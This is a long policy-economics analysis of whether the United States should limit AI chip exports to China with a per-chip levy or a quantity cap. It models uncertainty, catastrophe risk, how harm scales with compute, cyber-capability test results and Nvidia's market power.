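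Uncertainty about harm matters here even if it is unrelated to demand, because the price of permits that keep their value responds today to news about harm. In the base case, with a harm surprise of $4,000 in either direction, the formula in Pizer and Prest puts the advantage of such permits over a levy at about $417 million in the first period. Political noise, meaning revisions unrelated to costs or harm, cancels this advantage if it typically moves the government's view of the harm by $5,000 per chip. Estimates of the harm are unlikely to have changed enough in three months to explain Washington's reversal on the H20, and a buyer has little reason to save a licence that officials might cancel. This argument for permits therefore looks weak for chips, at least under recent American policy.

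Revision also has a limit with no counterpart in tax law, because the government can change the rule for future sales but can't recover chips it has already sold. If it holds chips back, it can still sell them next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Suppose the first chip is equally likely to do $2,000 or $10,000 of harm, and officials expect to find out which within a year. They can sell 667,000 chips now, which is the best total if the harm is $10,000, and another 267,000 later if it is $2,000. Waiting deprives buyers of a year's use of the chips held back.

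That is a reason to sell fewer chips at first, but not yet a reason for a cap, because a levy of about $16,700 would also reduce expected sales to 667,000. A cap is better only if a surge in demand under the levy could leave the rival with more chips than the government later wants it to have. In most cases the government can make up for a surge by selling less the following year. In the two-year example with lasting chips and a lasting shock, strong demand under the levy leads to 300,000 more sales than planned in the first year. The government then sells 864,000 chips in the second year, instead of the 964,000 it would have sold after a cap, and never needs to take any back. If demand and first-year sales were as expected, the government would want no new sales in the second year only if it learned that the first chip did about $26,000 of harm a year instead of $3,000. News that bad is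 possible with AI, but an argument for caps that depends on it is an argument about catastrophe.

Research on learning about climate damage gives even less support to the idea that uncertainty calls for holding back. Karp and Zhang (2001), in *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found that the prospect of learning hardly changes the best level of emissions, and that taxes are slightly better than quotas. Their *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages* (2006) found that a regulator that expects to learn should cut emissions slightly less now, presumably because it can adjust later, and that the prospect of learning again favours taxes. Both papers deal with damage that builds up slowly over decades, so they are a poor guide to a case in which the harm might arrive all at once.

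Buyers also make irreversible decisions, such as building a data centre before they know what chips will cost. A cap makes that cost less predictable than a levy does, but this may be only a slight reason to prefer a levy. *Prices vs. Quantities: The Irrelevance of Irreversibility* (Baldursson and von der Fehr, 2004) examined the same choice for firms that must make irreversible investments in pollution control. Under a quota, firms invested later and permit prices varied more. But with an interest rate of 5%, irreversibility raised the ratio of slopes above which a quota is the better choice only from 1 to about 1.02.

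### Catastrophe and unknown probabilities

Many people who worry about a rival's AI fear a small chance of an enormous loss, such as a crippling attack or a permanent shift in military power. Whether this risk favours a cap depends on how the chance of such a loss grows with the number of chips.

The size of a possible catastrophe can justify allowing fewer chips, but it favors a cap over a levy only if the risk accelerates as chips are added. Take a loss of $1 trillion. If every 100,000 chips add 0.1 percentage points to its probability, each chip adds $10,000 of expected harm to the base case. The level of harm, a, rises from 6 to 16, and the slope stays at 1. The government should be much stricter, with a cap of 467,000 chips or a levy of about $20,700 per chip, but the levy is still better by $450 million. Now suppose instead that the risk of the same loss starts at zero and that each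 further 100,000 chips add 0.03 percentage points more than the previous 100,000. The harm slope rises from 1 to 4, and the cap is better by $900 million.

In a 2009 paper on climate change, Weitzman argued that where evidence is scarce, the probability of ever-worse outcomes may fall so slowly that the expected loss has no upper limit. Applied literally to chips, this argument would rule out both a levy and a cap, leaving only a ban, because any sale would carry unlimited expected harm. Weitzman doesn't seem to have thought that it settled the choice of instrument. Karp and Traeger quote him as writing in 2018 that the theory "strongly advises a fixed price" for carbon dioxide, because marginal benefits are very flat within any one regulatory period, however bad the worst case might be. Baldursson and von der Fehr prove that a cap is clearly best if harm grows without limit beyond a level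 that the government knows, but Weitzman's 2009 argument doesn't assume a known threshold.

These calculations use probabilities that nobody really has for a rival's AI. In 2008, John Stranlund and Yakov Ben-Haim compared prices and quantities without probabilities, by asking which instrument keeps losses within a set limit over the widest range of errors. Pizer and Prest count the 2008 paper among those in which flatter harm still favours prices and steeper harm favours quantities. The running example follows the same pattern. If demand can be off by up to $6,000 and harm by up to $4,000, in any combination, the largest possible loss compared with the ideal is $817 million under the levy and $1.67 billion under the cap. With a steeper harm slope of 4, it is $2.13 billion under the levy and $833 million under the cap.

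Kang reached the opposite result for flat harm because his regulator doesn't know how harm and demand are related. In the base case, with the same $4,000 harm surprise, the covariance could be anything from −24 to 24. The average net gain under the levy could therefore range from $8.85 billion to $11.25 billion, while under the cap it is $9.6 billion whatever the covariance. A government that wanted the highest guaranteed average would choose the cap. But that guarantee protects against correlation between harm and demand, so it would be of little use to a government with good reason to think that chip demand mostly follows the advertising market.

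Officials may also care more about harm than about lost sales. If the first chip does $10,000 of harm and demand is strong, total harm reaches $17.05 billion under the levy and $11.2 billion under the cap. Once the gains from trade are counted as well, the levy has the better worst outcome, a net gain of $3.25 billion compared with $1.6 billion under the cap. The cap does worse here because, when demand is weak, it lets through chips that buyers hardly value. A defence ministry could therefore see the cap as the cautious choice, while a finance ministry could sincerely say the same of the levy.

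A defence ministry that insists that sales never exceed 800,000 chips could still use a levy, but the levy would have to be $20,000 to hold sales to that number when demand is strong. At that levy, only 200,000 chips would be sold when demand is weak. The average net gain would be $8.7 billion, compared with $9.6 billion under a cap of 800,000, so a government that needs a firm ceiling does better with a cap.

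## How harm grows with a rival's compute

The choice between a levy and a cap depends heavily on the harm slope, b, which officials can't look up. Compute leads to harm only if the rival turns it into capable AI systems, uses those systems to gain a military, cyber or economic advantage, and then uses that advantage against somebody. Harm might rise steeply at one of these steps and level off at another, and b reflects all of them together.

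### The doubling test

Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, and that danger grows exponentially with capability. Someone could easily believe both and conclude that harm must be convex, but that doesn't follow. Let K be the rival's total compute:

capability = c × ln K

harm = h × e^(k × capability)

Putting the first line into the second gives:

harm = h × e^(ck ln K) = h × K^p, where p = ck

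The logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving harm equal to h × K^p, where K is the rival's compute. Doubling compute therefore multiplies harm by 2^p. Marginal harm is p × h × K^(p−1), which rises with K only if p is greater than 1, so harm is convex only if doubling compute more than doubles harm. If p is 2, a doubling quadruples total harm, and the next chip adds twice as much harm as it would have before the doubling. If p is 0.5, a doubling raises total harm by 41%, and the next chip adds 29% less harm than it would have before.

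Exports add to a stock S that the rival already holds, so K = S + q. The harm slope over the range of possible sales is then:

b = (p − 1) × marginal harm / (S + q)

A larger stock makes the slope smaller relative to marginal harm. In the base case, the benefit slope is 2, and marginal harm is $14,000 at the best quantity of 800,000 chips. The table keeps this marginal harm fixed and shows how fast harm must grow before a cap beats a levy, assuming that harm and demand are unrelated.

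| Chips the rival already has | Smallest p that favours a cap | Effect on harm of doubling total compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| 800,000 | 3.3 | 9.8 times |
| 2 million | 5 | 32 times |

Convexity alone therefore doesn't justify a cap. Selling 800,000 chips to a rival that has 2 million adds only 40% to its stock, and marginal harm changes little over that range unless the harm curve is very steep.

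China's stock is well above zero. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that developers have used each recent generation of AI chips to train leading models for about four years, and that Chinese developers have trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. ("Hopper" is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200.) However, the formula treats old and new chips as interchangeable. If new chips can do something that no number of old chips can, the stock that matters is smaller.

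### From compute to capability

Some evidence supports the logarithm. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by "time horizon", the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It compares models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each doubling made the time horizon about 37% longer.

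The evidence covers only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues attribute part of the levelling off to Meta's decision to train every size of Llama on the same text. When they adjusted for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%, but the gains still levelled off somewhat.

Extra chips also let a rival run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The table below combines the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured with figures they cite for OpenAI's research. Its last column uses two estimates by the research group Epoch AI for its index of AI capability. Five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

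| What the rival doubles | Time horizon grows | Harm is convex only if doubling the time horizon multiplies it by more than | ...and a year of frontier progress multiplies it by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.37 times | 4.6 | 72 |
| Training and research compute | 1.51 times | 3.2 | 26 |
| All compute and research staff | 1.85 times | 2.2 | 9 |

The second and third rows show the effect once the better algorithms have arrived. The second row probably fits exports best, because chip sales don't give a rival more researchers, at least until AI systems can do the researchers' work. In that row, harm is convex only if this year's best model is at least 26 times as dangerous as last year's. Such a large increase seems unlikely from ordinary progress, but it might happen in a year when AI first becomes able to do something catastrophic.

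Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

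Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from the same data. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

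Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 times less, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

### Compute gaps and model lags

IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited sales of the H200 chip to China would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times (the detailed analysis puts the lower figure at 1.3). The result depends on how many chips China wants, whether making them takes factory capacity away from chips for American buyers, and whether American developers can use a faster, less precise number format that only the newest chips support.

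IFP published these figures in December 2025, just before the US decided to allow H200 sales. A cap and Chinese import restrictions then kept actual sales below the unlimited scenario. The figures also compare only one year's output, so they overstate the change in the two countries' total compute, though the additions could still be large. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

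On IFP's numbers, unlimited sales would multiply China's new compute relative to America's by 5 to 23. If Chinese developers increased their training compute that much, their models' time horizon would become two to four times as long, based on the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found. The best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so this increase would equal roughly eight to fourteen months of progress.

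Chinese models are now not far behind American ones. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

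A huge gap in compute and a small gap in capability are consistent with capability growing logarithmically with compute, but the lag is too short for compute and time alone to explain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer with 1/49 to 1/21 of the leader's compute should be 20 to 26 months behind. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. Bloomberg's analysts think they use their chips more efficiently. They may also learn from published research, train on the outputs of American models, or have more compute than official sales account for. We therefore can't infer from the lag how much capability another 100,000 chips would add.

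### From capability to harm

Cyber attacks provide the best evidence on the second link, because researchers can test models on simulated networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reviews these tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model of eighteen months earlier. The number of steps completed therefore grew about 3.3 times a year. If harm were proportional to that number, its growth would be well below every threshold in the last column of the table above.

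A rival's model can lag further behind in completed attacks than in average progress through them. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a web browser's software, the best American models were able to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

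The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, and 41 tasks is a small sample. Even so, a modest gap on general benchmarks went with a very large gap in finished attacks. Such a gap is expected when one failed step ruins the whole attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, Kimi K3 would need a success rate of about 93% per step to finish 10% of its attempts, while a model with a rate just under 99% would finish about 65%. Raising the per-step rate from there to 100% would add only 35 percentage points, compared with the 55 gained between 93% and 99%. Harm from this kind of attack may therefore rise steeply over one range of capability and then level off.

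Evidence on the other kinds of advantage is much weaker. IFP argues that more compute lets a country support more AI companies and run more AI agents, which suggests that economic gains grow at most in proportion to the number of chips. In models of military contests, the outcome usually depends on the ratio between the two sides' strengths, so the harm from a rival's chips also depends on how many chips the United States has.

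The last link, from capability to harm, depends on what the rival wants and how well its targets defend themselves. In 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a small number of intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski say such campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses like unpatched software and default passwords. Better maintenance by the targets would reduce the harm from a given capability, and probably b as well.

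### The case for steep harm

Automated AI research is the most plausible way for harm to pass the doubling test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With human researchers, doubling compute speeds up progress by 37%. If AI systems running on the same chips do all the research, doubling the chips also doubles the labour, so progress goes twice as fast.

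Suppose a rival's algorithms would otherwise become six times as efficient in a year. If the rival doubles its chips, they become about 12 times as efficient with human researchers and 36 times with AI researchers. Including the direct effect of the extra training compute, doubling its chips makes its models' time horizon after a year 1.8 times as long with human researchers and 3.1 times as long with AI researchers. If harm is proportional to time horizon, it is therefore slightly concave in compute with human researchers and clearly convex with AI researchers. Over several years, the effect of doubling the chips would grow in both cases, unless new ideas became harder to find.

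Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody knows by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time. This lower estimate suggests that AI's contribution to research matters less and chips matter more, which Tadepalli takes as support for restricting research compute.

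The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost a year later. If so, its acceleration is little evidence that advances in AI speed up further AI research.

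Harm might also rise steeply because a large enough lead could be decisive. A rival that got far ahead might be able to disable its opponents' defences or dictate terms to them, so the chips that took it past that point would add enormously to the harm. Decisions about chip sales might affect who leads. IFP's estimates for the B30A, a stronger chip that Washington refused to sell, range from an American lead of 4 times to a Chinese lead of 1.1 times in new compute. If the danger jumps when China draws level, a cap that keeps it just behind would be very valuable. But China could draw level in one year's new compute and still be behind in total compute or capability, and the United States could respond by building more data centres.

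Some people compare AI chips with enriched uranium. International inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as enough for a bomb. A state with 20 kilograms can't build one, and another five might make it a nuclear power. Here a firm limit is clearly better than a charge per kilogram. But even with uranium, harm rises this steeply only over a narrow range. A second bomb takes about another 25 kilograms, so the number of bombs grows roughly in proportion to the stock.

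A more serious difference is that inspectors know roughly where the threshold for a bomb is, but nobody knows where one for compute might be. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, each additional chip in that range has the same chance of crossing it and so adds the same expected harm, even though the actual harm would come all at once. The same is true of any catastrophe whose probability rises steadily with the number of chips. The uranium comparison therefore supports a cap only if intelligence agencies or AI researchers can narrow down where the danger begins.

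### The case for flat or falling harm

Many harmful uses of AI need little compute. The British cyber centre's simulated attack cost about £65 per full attempt. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign used an American company's commercial model, so it didn't need Chinese chips to run the AI. For attacks like these, the number of attempts rises at most in proportion to the chips, and attackers find fewer easy targets with each new round, which would put p at or below 1.

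If p is below 1, a levy's lead over a cap is larger than when harm is flat. In the base case, if p is 0.5 and the rival already has 600,000 chips, the harm slope is −0.5 and the levy's lead grows from $900 million with flat harm to about $1.1 billion.

The weakness of this argument is that cheap attacks work on badly defended targets. Kimi K3 could sometimes get through a poorly protected network, but it failed on all 41 browser flaws, and flaws like those could give an attacker access to even careful users. Low costs also support the opposite conclusion, because a state that can run thousands of attacks at once may overwhelm defenders who could handle a few. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest this when they note that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

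A related argument is that China has already reached the dangerous level. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by the end of July 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published model, and limits on future chip sales can't undo its release. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) similarly concluded from Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations that unmonitored compute may soon be enough to build dangerous systems, or may already be enough. A commenter replied that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

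A model can reach one dangerous level of capability without reaching the others. One that can break into a neglected office network may be far from able to automate AI research. American officials seem to think that China has yet to reach some important levels. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to reports that a preview model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

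The last argument is that better algorithms can replace chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a limit on chips delays a rival by only months. Finding the algorithms does not seem to take much compute either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past discoveries developers could have made under various limits on compute. It concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, and that halving or doubling a limit would change little.

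But a better algorithm also makes every chip more useful. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithms multiply compute by a factor A, so harm becomes h × (AK)^p. At a given number of chips, marginal harm and the harm slope both rise by a factor of A^p. If p is 1.5 in the base case and algorithms become twice as efficient, the slope rises from 1 to 2.8. That is above the benefit slope of 2, so the cap becomes the better instrument if demand stays the same. Fast algorithmic progress can reduce the compute needed for a particular capability so much that it can't be denied to anyone, and at the same time make each additional chip more dangerous at the frontier.

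Many algorithms also work best with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these innovations could account for less than a tenfold gain. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 28 times at 10^17, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A rival with few chips could copy such an algorithm and still gain much less from it than a rival with many.

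This dependence on scale also matters for automated research, because AI systems that invent better algorithms would gain less from them without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is probably small. AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the results much.

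### What researchers have measured

IFP and CFR counted chips, Whitfill and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute, and the British and American institutes tested how well particular models attack computer networks. None of them estimated b, which describes how harm changes as a rival gets more compute.

Researchers could come closer by combining two of these designs. They could run the cyber tests on a family of models that share their algorithms and differ only in training compute, and measure how fast successful attacks increase with each doubling of compute. The Llama and Qwen models from the time-horizon study are probably too weak for this. They date from 2024, when even the best public models made almost no progress on the British cyber centre's simulated attack. A leading AI company could train a suitable family, but it might not publish the results. In METR's *Independent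 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

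## What is lost when sales are limited

The other half of the slope rule is the benefit slope, f, which is the rate at which the value of an additional chip falls as sales grow. Prices and profits give some evidence of this value, so it should be easier to measure than harm. But f depends on whose gains the government counts, and several parties gain from a chip sale, including buyers in the rival state.

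### Whose gain counts

In the running example, suppose demand is as expected and 400,000 chips are sold. The last buyer values a chip at $22,000 more than it costs to supply. If every buyer pays that premium, the total is $8.8 billion, which goes to the seller, the treasury or both. Buyers who would have paid more keep a further $1.6 billion of value. The calculations so far have counted both amounts, as someone concerned with world welfare would.

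An American official might not count what Chinese companies gain. The exporting country's gain is then the premium times the number of chips, (θ − fq)q. Selling one more chip lowers the premium on all the others, so the marginal gain is θ − 2fq, and the benefit slope doubles from f to 2f. This official should limit sales more strictly, and in the base case, where b is 1, the best quantity falls from 800,000 chips to 480,000. Even if the chips did no harm, the country would gain by limiting sales to raise the price.

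The choice between a tax and a cap also changes. A cap keeps sales fixed after a demand shock, so the error is the full amount by which sales should have changed. A tax lets sales change, and it does better than a cap whenever they change by less than twice as much as they should.

With competing sellers, sales under a levy move by ε/f. If everyone's gain counts, sales should move by ε/(f + b), and by the test the levy wins when b < f, which is Weitzman's rule. If only the exporting country's gain counts, sales should move by ε/(2f + b), and the levy wins only when b is below zero, so the cap is better whenever harm is convex. In the base case the cap then leads by $450 million, the same amount by which the levy leads when buyers' gains also count.

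A tax collects the same amount on every chip regardless of demand, so when demand surges, buyers keep the extra value. Under a cap, the surge raises the price, and whoever holds the right to sell collects the increase. The exporting country benefits only if that holder is one of its own companies or its treasury.

### One dominant seller

A competitive model fits this market poorly, since Nvidia's gross margin was still 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A dominant seller takes into account that selling more lowers its price. The two conditions below are this report's own derivations from the same straight lines as before, not taken from a published paper.

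If the levy is t, a single seller earns (θ − fq − t)q. Its profit is highest where θ − 2fq − t = 0, so it sells

q = (θ − t) / (2f)

A demand shock therefore moves sales by ε/(2f), half as far as under competition, because the seller responds to a surge partly by raising its price. The same test then gives:

- If only the exporting country's gain counts, sales ought to move by ε/(2f + b). The levy wins if 1/(2f) < 2/(2f + b), which simplifies to b < 2f. Its advantage is σ²(2f − b) / (8f²).
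- If the buyers' gain counts too, sales ought to move by ε/(f + b). The levy wins if 1/(2f) < 2/(f + b), which simplifies to b < 3f. Its advantage is σ²(3f − b) / (8f²).

The table applies these rules to the running example, where f is 2, with the best levy and the best cap in each case.

| Sellers | Whose gain counts | Levy wins if | Better instrument when b = 2 | Better instrument when b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
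| Many, competing | Everyone's | b < f | Neither | Cap, by $900m |
| Many, competing | Exporting country's | b < 0 | Cap, by $900m | Cap, by $1,800m |
| One | Exporting country's | b < 2f | Levy, by $225m | Neither |
| One | Everyone's | b < 3f | Levy, by $450m | Levy, by $225m |

Market power strengthens the case for a tax, because a tax's main fault is that sales vary too much under it, and they vary less when one seller dominates. For the same reason, if harm and demand tend to rise together, this weakens the case for a tax only half as much as it would under competition.

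Even without a government limit, a dominant seller facing average demand would sell only 750,000 chips, half as many as competing sellers would. In the base case, that is below the 800,000 that would be best for everyone together, so a government that counted the buyers' gain would have no reason to restrict sales on average. The conditions above apply only when harm is serious enough for the cap to bind even when demand is weak.

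They also rely on the seller being free to choose its output. Nvidia currently sells everything its suppliers can make, so a surge in Chinese demand might change where chips go without changing how many exist. If Nvidia kept its Chinese shipments fixed regardless of demand, a levy would work like a cap.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent

The next table again uses average demand and 400,000 chips. In every row, the rival gets the same compute and its companies keep the same $1.6 billion, but the $8.8 billion of scarcity rent ends up in different places.

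| Arrangement | Treasury | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of $22,000, competing sellers | $8.8bn | $0 |
| Levy of $14,000, one seller | $5.6bn | $3.2bn |
| Cap, with the rights given to the seller | $0 | $8.8bn |
| Cap, with the rights auctioned to competing bidders | $8.8bn | $0 |

The levy is lower with one seller because that seller already holds back sales. Without a limit, it would earn $11.25 billion. A cap that almost halves its sales costs it only $2.45 billion, because each remaining chip sells for more, while an equally strict levy costs it $8.05 billion. A dominant seller therefore has good reason to fight the levy much harder than the cap, provided it gets the rights under the cap for free. Its country loses $2.45 billion either way, since the levy revenue stays at home. The buyers lose about $4 billion.

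An auction raises this much only if several bidders can use the rights. If Nvidia is the only company with suitable chips to sell, it can bid almost nothing and win. Chinese buyers would also bid little for the rights, because they would expect Nvidia to charge them the chip's full value. AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips, makes a comparable product, but in far smaller numbers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that the American cap would allow about 787,500 of Nvidia's H200s and 29,600 of AMD's equivalent. A minimum bid would raise more, but it would work much like a levy.

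Nvidia may not be collecting the whole rent. IFP reports that Chinese buyers were offered H200s at about $27,000 each, while American online sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so this gap doesn't prove that Chinese buyers were offered a discount. But Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that the company charges uniform prices and gives scarce chips first to customers with data centres and financing ready. A seller that rations this way leaves part of the rent to whoever gets the chips, or to smugglers who resell them.

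### How steep the benefit slope is

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how Chinese demand for AI chips responds to price, but Nvidia's margin allows a rough guess. A profit-maximising monopolist raises its price until a further 1% increase would reduce sales by 1% divided by its margin. If Nvidia prices this way, its 74.8% margin implies that a 1% price increase would reduce sales by about 1.3%.

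According to IFP, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. If they wanted two million at $27,000 each, the benefit slope would be about $1,000 for each further 100,000 chips. If they really wanted only 800,000 at that price, it would be about $2,500. The invented slope of $2,000 falls between these figures.

This guess could easily be wrong. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, and a seller that can't meet demand may be charging less than the profit-maximising price. The margin also covers all of Nvidia's customers, not only those in China. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said shipments of H200-generation chips were pulling the company's gross margin down. A lower margin in China would suggest more price-sensitive buyers and a flatter slope, which favours a cap, though the 25% charge on those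 sales could also explain it.

Chinese buyers have probably become more sensitive to price because they now have alternatives. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But the alternatives are scarce for now. IFP estimates that one million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as the AI chips China could make in 2026. A levy might therefore change sales only a little over a few months, but it could send most buyers to Huawei over several years.

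### What sellers have lost

Nvidia's own figures for China vary widely. In August 2025 it put the Chinese data-centre market at about $50 billion for the year, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. Fortune reported that Nvidia's sales billed to China in the latest quarter were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, and that Colette Kress, its finance chief, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. A year later, licensed H200 sales to China were less than 1% of a quarter's data-centre revenue of $89 billion. In the following quarter they were $2.4 billion, or about 2%.

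Chip counts suggest a larger trade than Nvidia's revenue figure does. IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year before, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). But 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue would equal sales of about 33,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Most of the chips IDC counted must have been other models, or have reached China in ways that Nvidia's figure leaves out. Estimates of Chinese demand based on Nvidia's disclosures could therefore be far off.

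In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when Washington put their Chinese customers on its export-control lists. They compared these suppliers with unaffected ones of similar size in the same industry. The affected companies' share prices fell by an extra 2.5%, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell too. Three years later, they had not made up for the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

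Part of the damage went beyond what the rules required. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed companies. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern after the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. The affected companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

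The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing ones elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which sold more to listed companies until the Dutch government restricted its exports several years later.

These findings show that losing customers is expensive, but they are little help in estimating f. The researchers measured the cost of losing particular buyers entirely, whereas f describes how much more each additional withheld chip would cost. Most of the losses also predate the AI boom. A company that couldn't replace a Chinese customer in 2019 was in a very different position from Nvidia in 2026, which had more orders than it could fill.

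*Back & Forth 5*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepts that controls reduce profits. But in response to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, it argues that American companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more than lost exports. On this view, the worst outcome is that a foreign supplier takes the sale, China catches up sooner, and Chinese products then displace American ones in other markets. That is an argument for getting other countries to join the controls, but it also means accepting that controls other countries ignore could reduce American sales without protecting the American lead.

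### Chips that Americans would have bought

If factories are full, limiting sales to China may cost Americans almost nothing, because other buyers can take the chips or the capacity. IFP examined this for the H200 in March 2026 and reached different conclusions for existing chips and chips Nvidia had yet to make.

It found only weak evidence that exporting existing chips would deprive Americans of them. Nvidia had a stock of up to 950,000 H200s, and worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as customers moved to newer models. But people still wanted to use the older chips. The typical price of renting an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, and by November 2026 some customers were renewing contracts for chips of that generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney.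 Some Americans might well have bought the stock at the price offered to China.

For new chips, the evidence of displacement was strong. H200s and American customers' chips both need advanced silicon wafers, fast memory and specialised packaging. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for one of its most advanced processes was three times its capacity. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory makers can't increase their output, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. America would then lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gains, because the B200 is much faster. IFP presents this as an upper limit, since any increase in memory production would reduce the loss.

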